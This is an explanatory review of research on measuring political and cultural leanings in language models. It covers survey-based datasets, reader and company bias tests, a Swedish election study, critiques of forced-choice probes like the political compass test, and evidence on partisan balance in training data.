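Opinion polls record what different groups of people think, so researchers can put a poll's questions to a model and see which groups' answers its own resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using Pew Research Center polls of Americans. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls, on topics from guns to personal relationships. It also contains the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

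### How OpinionQA scores a match

People within a group disagree, so OpinionQA compares the full spread of answers. It compares the share of a group's members who chose each option with the probability the model gives to that option's letter as the next thing it would write. Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately.

Suppose a question has four options, and people and a model answer it like this (the numbers are invented):

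| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The researchers measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least movement of answers needed to turn one spread into the other. Moving a share of the answers by one option adds that share to the distance. People put 0.4 of their answers on the first option and the model puts 0.1 there, so 0.3 of the model's answers must move from the second option to the first. People put 0.7 on the first two options together and the model puts 0.3 there, so 0.4 must move from the third option to the second. Likewise, 0.3 must move from the fourth option to the third. The WD is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0.

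With N options, the distance can be at most N − 1, which happens when everyone picks the first option and the model always picks the last. The score for a question is therefore 1 − WD/(N − 1), which in this case is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. A model's score with a group is the average over all the questions, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

This measure accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and one that always answered "not at all" would score 0. A measure that ignored the order would score both 0.

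But the score doesn't show why a model's answers differ from people's. In the example above, a model that always gave people's most common answer, "a great deal", would score 0.67, the same as the model with the reversed opinions. A model that chose among the four options at random would score 0.83. So a low score can come from too much certainty as well as from different opinions, and a fairly high score need not reflect any opinion. This is one of several doubts about using surveys on models.

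### What OpinionQA found in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. None matched the opinions of the American public well. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

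The base models' answers were closest to the opinions of people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's models that were also trained on human feedback were closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. AI21's human-feedback model still resembled the base models, so such training does not seem to always cause this shift.

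The shift is easy to overstate. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans, 0.792 with moderates and 0.774 with liberals. Its later human-feedback model text-davinci-003 scored 0.661, 0.705 and 0.721 with the same groups. The later model was closer to liberals than to very conservative Americans, but further from liberals than davinci was.

The model's certainty probably explains much of that drop. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while members of real groups disagree with one another, even about guns. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with exaggerated versions of each group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most popular answer, it matched liberals and moderates well. They describe its answers, such as over 99% approval of Joe Biden, as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.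 On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

People aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services were among the groups that had low scores with all nine models. Most political arguments about AI bias overlook these groups. Their members may find a model's answers unfamiliar for reasons that have little to do with political party.

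### The same comparison across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, built from 2,556 questions in two international surveys. The Anthropic researchers gave these questions to one of the company's own models. Their similarity measure also compares distributions of answers, but it ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, even when the researchers asked the questions in Russian.

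Here too, the model was much more certain than people are. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. So even people in the country that the model resembled most answered this question very differently.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. They used only ten survey questions, which are the basis of a well-known map of the world's cultures. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. Tao and colleagues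 placed each model on the map and measured its distance from every country.

GPT-4o's answers were very close to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. Their average distance from a country was 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed more in how secular they were. The closeness to Finland is more striking because the instructions told the models to answer as "an average human being" (or in similar words, such as "world citizen"), and Finns are not very typical of people worldwide. The test therefore measures the model's picture of a typical person, which may differ from the opinions it would express in a conversation.

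These studies support the fairly modest conclusion that models from 2020 to 2024 answered surveys more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Haslett and colleagues later found that even Chinese models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people, which is consistent with this conclusion.

### Tests of more recent models

Few people give an assistant a survey form, so most of the newer tests use requests that are closer to ordinary use.

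Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford used readers' own judgments to measure political slant in language models. They showed 10,007 Americans answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, without naming the models. The readers compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Readers thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest, about four times as far as Google's, which they saw as close to neutral. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises them as unbiased.

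One answer that readers judged left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, so it is understandable that readers found it one-sided. But Hall acknowledges that readers may also see slant in an answer that is simply correct.

AI companies have published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's charged language. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than older models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o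 and 0.138 for o3. Bias was slight on calm questions and moderate on angry ones, and angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If, for illustration, only one answer in a thousand concerned a contested political question, up to a tenth of those answers could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

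A month later, Anthropic published a test of six models, using thousands of paired prompts across hundreds of political stances. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example of a pair: a request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and a request to argue that the Act weakens it. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both. Fortune (2025) lists scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

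Claude did the grading, which invites suspicion, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply merely described the issue as complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. The graders applied different standards of fairness even in a test as simple as comparing two essays.

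The Washington Post reused the questions of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall for a test in June 2026, but limited answers to 30 words. In Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a reporter sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with left-leaning arguments only:

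- OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 80%
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 70%
- Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab: 50%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 43%
- Grok 4.3: 40%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7%

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments once. It argued for abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way. Thirty-word answers leave little room for a second view, but Gemini included one 93% of the time. The Post asked each question five times, and the shares of each kind of answer stayed fairly stable.

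### The Swedish election study

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. In the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election, they tested six models on 107 policy proposals, 97 from online guides that match voters with parties and ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media post, and gave each combination a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable wording. This made 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged how far each text supported or opposed the proposal.

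With the neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, Gemini on 43 and Grok on 9. Bruinsma and colleagues then scored each model's average position on each proposal from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour) and compared it with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at an average distance of about 1.5, but other parties were nearly as close. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

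Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. It averaged +1.2 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged almost exactly 0. Overall, Grok was about as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, as to the Social Democrats. In October, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarized the results as showing no clear preference for any party.

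One reason to be careful with that summary is that models tended to support whatever proposal they had to write about. Under the neutral wording, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, though the two proposals would change the law in opposite directions. The wording may have encouraged this, since the researchers' example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that supports proposals from both the left and the right ends up in the middle because its positions partly cancel out, not because it is balanced on any particular issue.

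The other reason is the scoring method. The researchers coded party positions as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be closest to whichever party took the mildest positions, whatever those positions were. Because GPT is so cautious, its closeness to the Social Democrats may reflect how strongly the parties answered more than what they believe.

### Why the same model can lean left and sit in the centre

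Results for three companies show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Source | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American readers' judgments, 2025 | Harrison | strongest left slant | close to neutral | second strongest left slant |
| Equal help for both sides, 2025 | Fortune | 89% even-handed | 97% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Short answers to political questions, June 2026 | The Decoder | 80% left-leaning only | 7% left-leaning only | 40% left-leaning only |
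| Swedish writing tasks, summer 2026 | Bruinsma and colleagues | mostly balanced on 77 of 107 issues | mostly balanced on 43 | mostly balanced on 9 |

OpenAI's models look the most slanted in two of these tests and the most balanced in another. Google's look fairly balanced in all four, but they are not neutral by every measure. Gemini was the most progressive of the American models in the descriptions of political figures that Buyl and colleagues collected.

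The country is part of the explanation. Arguing against the death penalty counts as left-leaning in the United States, where most people have supported it for decades, but the death penalty is not among the 107 Swedish issues. Bruinsma and colleagues mention a similarly designed study in the United States that found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the models look more central in Sweden because Swedish politics is further to the left. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a model could give similar answers in both countries but be called left-leaning only in the United States.

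The opinions a model expresses also depend on the task. A model limited to 30 words may give only the side it leans towards, while the same model writing a report has room for the other side. On a multiple-choice quiz, a model may refuse to answer, which doesn't show which way it would lean in an essay. The Brookings Institution's *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

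The tests also use different standards. American readers compared answers with their own sense of fairness, OpenAI used its own rules, the Post counted arguments, and the Swedish team used party positions. None of these standards is obviously the right one, and some don't measure left against right at all. A July 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board, covered in Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), found chatbots far more likely to criticize democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue that a single left-right scale is not enough to describe a model.

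Finally, companies replace their models every few months. American readers found DeepSeek's models close to neutral in 2025, but a newer DeepSeek model came second only to OpenAI's in the Post's test, which used the same questions. The judges and the length of the answers had also changed, so the newer model may not fully explain the difference. Findings can also differ when they are only a month apart. In May 2026, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A month later, the Post found that Grok leaned left more often than right.

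The American tests of 2025 and 2026 nevertheless agree that most models still lean left more often than right when someone asks a short, open question about American politics. Developers can build a model that seldom leans left, as Gemini shows. There is much less evidence about other countries, and the Swedish results do not justify extending the American pattern to them.

### Resembling one group and being biased against another

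A model whose default answers most resemble those of liberals is not necessarily biased against conservatives. Some group will always be the closest, even if the model is not close to any group, as was true of text-davinci-003.

Bias against a group is better understood as treating its members worse, by refusing their requests, writing them weaker essays or misdescribing their beliefs. Anthropic's paired prompts test for this, while OpinionQA and the Post's questions test for resemblance. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Grok 4 gave nearly equal help to both sides in 2025, but Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its short answers in 2026. Such a model may write as good an essay against the Affordable Care Act for a conservative as it writes in favour for a liberal, but give the liberal case to someone who only asks what to think of the Act.

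Conversely, a model that stays neutral on every open question might still refuse more requests from one side, and a survey of its opinions would not reveal this. In the Swedish study, the models rarely refused anything. On average, they wrote a text against a proposal at least 97% of the time when asked, and a text in favour between 83% and 93% of the time. Because the proposals came from both left and right, these averages cannot show whether either side got worse service.

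The resemblance between a model's default answers and a particular group's opinions matters most to the dispute over imposition when the user has expressed no view. Unequal treatment matters even when the user's instructions are clear, and it is a more serious failing when the developer promises that the model will do what anyone asks.

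## The view that models have no stable opinions to measure

Comparing a model's answers with those of Democrats or Finns makes sense only if the model would answer in much the same way when the question was worded slightly differently. Some researchers doubt that it would. Suppose a model favours lower immigration when a user asks for its "view" and opposes it when a user asks for its "thoughts". A survey that used only one of these words would record an opinion that the other word would have reversed, and critics would struggle to say which opinion the developer had imposed.

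Such cases could mean that models have no values, or only that surveys are a poor way to find them. The evidence for the second explanation is much stronger.

### The political compass test

Much of the dispute is about the political compass test, an online questionnaire written for people. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on subjects from the economy to religion and sex. Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The site uses an unpublished formula to turn the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian.

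Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. Röttger and colleagues gave the test's statements to ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without that demand. Four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of these unusable answers. In 95 the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, which the test cannot score.

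Some earlier researchers saw forcing a model to take a side as a way to bring out its hidden bias. Röttger and colleagues reply that if a model would not normally take a side, the side it takes under pressure is weak evidence about the model. The pressure also worked inconsistently. Their most forceful prompt warned that unless the model chose, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 still hardly ever chose.

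They then worded the opening question in ten slightly different ways for two compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion. Those two results are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

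The answers changed again when the researchers asked the models for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, still with a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved the other way on any statement. Some of the apparent opinions in the multiple-choice test may therefore have been little more than a tendency to agree.

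But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. How far left they were had no stable answer, though which side they were on did, at least within the multiple-choice format. (In the written pieces, most of the changes on economic statements were towards the right.)

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that extra training can also make a model's scores unstable. They trained four open models further on eight collections of text, half political and half neutral, and ran the test 2,693 times. Neutral text shifted the scores about as often as political text did. The wording of the prompt affected the scores too, but the settings that control randomness in a model's output made little difference. A second questionnaire, 8 Values, gave similar results. Kamal and colleagues think this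 counts against the tests, because people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

If a model's answers about taxes or religion change after it is trained on neutral text, the tests may be unreliable. A more worrying explanation is that the developer has given the model a value that nobody chose. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether this happened or whether the training changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions.

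### Options labelled "A"

OpinionQA measures a model's opinion by the probability it gives to each option's letter. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models and found that the letters themselves influence the result, with models tending to favour "A" whatever answer it stood for.

Their main test used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which covers sex, income, health insurance and other topics. To cancel out the effect of the letters labelling the options, they shuffled the options and averaged the answers over the different orders. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. Assistants' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the answers Americans give. This was true of 19 of the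 25 questions even for GPT-4, which came closest to the human answers.

Perhaps nobody should expect a chatbot to give sensible answers to census questions about sex or health insurance, since they don't apply to it. The results for opinion polls are more troubling. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis with the polls in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, models again seemed closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. A model can match such a group without having any opinion. For example, if 50% of moderates and 80% of conservatives support a policy, a model that picks at random will support it half the time and match the moderates perfectly.

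In the OpinionQA polls, the answers of people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics were among the most evenly spread, while those of widowed people and people over 65 were among the least. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models best matched the first set of groups and that models in general matched widowed and older people poorly. The base models' apparent agreement with moderates may therefore reflect only near-random answering. This problem does not affect studies in which people judged written answers, because those studies did not use lettered options.

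### Three assumptions about culture

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions that researchers make when they describe a model as culturally closer to one country than another. They ran their tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

The first assumption, which they call stability, is that a model's leaning should stay the same when the test changes in form but not in meaning. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the options, and asked for either a number or the text of the chosen option. On their scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring options are 0.33 apart, and the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, about a third of that distance. The changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than this standard deviation. Two research teams could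 therefore disagree about which country a model resembles only because they listed the options in opposite orders.

The models were also unstable when nobody asked about their values directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of the six dimensions. So did telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, although there is no obvious reason for these roles to prefer different letters. Preferences about hierarchy were steadier. They varied with the number of points on the rating scale, but not significantly with the role, the request for reasons, or whether the model rated the letters together or separately.

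Extrapolability is the assumption that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Khan and colleagues had models answer a values survey as people from 65 countries would, then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched these little better than chance. The same happened with the real survey answers of people in those countries, so the result is an argument against short surveys in general, not evidence that models lack values. It is still a good reason to be careful with a map drawn from ten questions, such as the one that put GPT-4o next to Finland.

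Finally, steerability is the assumption that the right prompt will make a model answer as people from a given culture do. The researchers told the models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of 15 countries. With an instruction adapted from earlier research, the average distance between the models' answers and people's was 6.14 times the average distance between one country's answers and another's. A program that searched for better prompts, using real survey answers as examples, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, a country's answers were on average closer to another country's than to those of a model told to answer as its people would. The gap may be somewhat inflated, since a country's average lies nearer the middle of the scale than most single answers do. The large improvement also suggests that the first instruction was poor.

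### Whether GPT-4o values lives unequally

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), however, argued in *Utility Engineering* that large models have coherent values, which become more coherent as the models become more capable. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as the model itself receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose "A" would count as indifferent.

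They then gave each state x an average score μx and a variance σx², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart two scores are, relative to the noise, the more reliably the model should pick the higher one. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. The scores also had some bearing on free-text answers. Asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

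By this method, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice had produced the inequality, so they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two different scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" every time. They did not repeat the original analysis exactly, because they averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, but the contrast between the two scales does not depend on that.

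The result shows that a forced choice is not enough to establish that GPT-4o values American lives less, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is impartial either. A model trained to treat people equally may well choose "no preference" whenever it can and still favor some people when it has to pick. Mazeika and colleagues had themselves noted that GPT-4o might deny any such preference if asked outright. Similarly, *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing of models, reports that models don't report less respectable values such as hedonism when questioned directly but reveal them in response to less direct prompts.

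Which scale is more informative depends on what people use the model for. A chatbot can decline to rank nationalities, but a program that relies on the model to decide which of two patients gets the last hospital bed needs an answer, so the model's leaning under a forced choice would matter there.

### Deep and shallow biases

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate answers that stay the same when a question is reworded from answers that change. They asked a model the same question 30 times and measured the share of replies that gave the most common answer, the direct rate (DR). Then they worked the question into 30 everyday situations and measured how often that same answer came back, the framed rate (FR). The bias depth score is DR × FR.

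Olmo 3, for example, named the monarch every time it was told to choose a random popular butterfly, and 93% of the time when the request was reworded as an everyday question, such as which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Its score was 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93. When told to choose a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of replies but in only 13% of the reworded versions, for a score of about 0.10. Vo and colleagues call an answer biased if DR is above 0.65. The bias is deep if the score is also above 0.40, and shallow otherwise.

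One study tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 4,442 prompt families, each consisting of one question and its reworded versions. On average, 13.2% of the families showed a deep bias and 39.6% showed a shallow one, which disappeared when the setting changed. A researcher who asked each question in only one way would have counted both kinds as biases, though three-quarters of them were shallow.

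These prompts call for arbitrary choices, not political views. A model that names the monarch every time it is asked for a random butterfly is failing to be random rather than expressing an opinion. The study therefore doesn't show what share of political skews are deep.

In Olmo 3, deep biases rose only from 9.8% of families after pretraining to 12.6% by the end of post-training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, but their evidence is mixed. Further training on varied answers cut deep biases from 10.8% to 6.3% and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. Shallow biases fell by more percentage points, but both kinds fell by about two-fifths of their starting level. The conclusion has better support from a simpler remedy, a standing instruction to give more varied answers, which removed about 15% of the deep biases and 23%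 of the shallow ones.

### Measuring a lean despite the noise

One reply to the sceptics is to ask each question in so many ways that the effects of wording average out. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected 156,240 responses to the political compass statements from six models, using 420 variations of the prompt. Some variations asked for one of the four options and others for free text, and most told the model to answer as a particular kind of person. The answers varied a great deal, especially when the prompt specified a political orientation. But Wright and colleagues also looked for sentences with nearly the same meaning across responses, and found that the same justifications recurred often, even where the models took different positions. A model's arguments may therefore be more stable than its positions. This stability is fairly limited, though, since the method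 discarded 95% of the sentences, many of them because they did not recur often enough.

Researchers can also check whether different questionnaires agree. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the political compass test by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many different tests. This agreement is better evidence of the lean's direction than of its size, and if the tests share a flaw, such as forced choices, they could all be wrong. The paper limits its conclusions to positions on the test, not political reasoning in general.

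Realistic writing tasks avoid forced choices, and the Swedish election study combined them with several wordings of each request. It is also possible to do without questions altogether. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predict what parties have actually written and said, in 37 languages. Their main measure is perplexity. For a text of L tokens to which the model gives probability P, it is

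2^(−(1/L) log₂ P).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Across ten languages, the programmes of nationalist and radical-right parties were usually the hardest for language models to predict, and those of social democrats the easiest. Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families in each language, giving 4 points to the most predictable and 0 to the least, so equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8.

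On speeches from the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right one, but 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group. These differences do not fit a simple preference for the left. The instruction-trained models showed much the same pattern as the base models, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

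These results can't change with the wording of a survey question, because the method doesn't use one. But a model can predict a text well without agreeing with it. Social democrats may write more conventional prose, or the training corpus may have contained more of their writing. Lerner and Yvon treat the differences as a matter of fairness, not opinion. They found that the groups whose speeches the models predicted badly also tended to get worse translations.

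### What a sound probe requires

Ye and colleagues found mixed results across the literature. Some studies report that models express consistent values when researchers paraphrase or translate the questions. Consistency tends to be lower on controversial topics, and models are generally more reliable on personality tests than on political opinions. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a probe works because a similar one did. They have to show that it does, which takes several checks:

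- **Wording and format.** The probe should vary everything that ought not to matter, including the phrasing, the order of the options and the answer format, and sample each version repeatedly. A lean that is smaller than the variation between versions is not worth reporting as a lean.
- **Agreement and chance.** It should include statements worded in both directions, because some models agree with a statement and also with its opposite. It should also compare the model with one that answers at random.
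- **Neutral answers.** It should let the model decline to take a side and report how often it does. Results from forced choices can still be useful if the researchers present them as such.
- **Realism.** It should resemble the use that people are worried about. Ye and colleagues report that values measured by forced choices often differ from those that appear in conversation.

Khan and colleagues add that researchers should register their plans in advance, as many social scientists do, so that they cannot pick the format that gives the most striking result. Test questions may also have appeared in the training data, in which case the model may repeat an answer it has seen.

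Even a probe that passes all these checks supports only a limited claim. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims about a particular setting over "global" ones about what a model believes. One local claim is that GPT-5.5 mostly gave one-sided, left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's 30-word test. The global claim that GPT-5.5 is left-wing would need similar results from long answers, other topics and other countries.

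### How an unstable skew can still affect users

Suppose a model argues against reducing immigration under 60% of the wordings of a question, and in favour under the other 40%. Nobody could predict its answer to a new wording with much confidence, and it would be misleading to say that the model has an opinion on immigration. But if a million people each asked once, and the wordings were equally common, about 600,000 would read an argument against reducing immigration and about 400,000 an argument in favour. The model would still have a skew without a stable opinion, because a skew is a tendency across many answers.

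The sceptics' case is stronger when the variation has no overall direction. If half the wordings produced one answer and half the other, the model would favour neither side. Users could still fairly complain that their answer depended on how they happened to phrase the question, but not that somebody else was imposing values on them.

People's wording often reflects their opinions. Someone who wants less immigration may ask about "controlling the border", and someone who wants more may ask about "welcoming newcomers". If the model's answers follow such cues, each user may hear their own opinion back, and a survey with neutral wording would miss this. If the cues have little effect, both users get whatever lean the model has. To find out which happens, researchers need to test the wordings that people on each side use, as well as paraphrases the researchers write.

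## What the training text contributes

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether text can change a model's politics by further training two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They assembled left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of news articles, and three matching collections of Reddit posts, all of roughly the same size. They filtered out hateful text because they wanted to measure the effect of ordinary partisan writing. They then continued pretraining each model on each collection and gave the resulting models the political compass test.

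Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models toward that text's leaning. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the test's social axis. Most other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa extremely partisan by training it on more text for longer, but its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never came close to either end of the scale.

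The compass test is a weak instrument for this purpose, since Kamal and colleagues later found that neutral text moves a model's scores about as often as political text does. But Feng and colleagues also got a result that doesn't depend on the test, by turning the partisan versions of RoBERTa into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning versions were slightly better at recognizing hate speech against Black people, scoring about 90, compared with 88 to 89 for the right-leaning versions. The left-leaning versions were also stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from left-leaning media, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. The versions differed only in the partisan text they were trained on, so that text very probably caused these differences.

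This shows that text can shift a model, at least a small one trained on a large amount of text from one side at the end of its training. Real corpora mix all sides, so we next need to know the proportions.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues measured the political leaning of the pretraining data for three models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose data is public and doesn't overlap. They drew 500,000 documents at random from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the other collections, excluding code, mathematics and text that was not in English. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its wording, its positions and the issues it covered. Most documents were labelled neutral, because that label included everything unrelated to politics.

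| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
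| Preference data | Olmo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six collections. The two post-training collections had less political content than the pretraining collections, but that content was much more one-sided.

The accuracy of these ratios depends on the labels. Ceron and colleagues tested their method on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled. It correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labelled most of the remaining left-leaning articles neutral. If it made the same mistakes on the corpora, the true imbalance is larger than the table shows.

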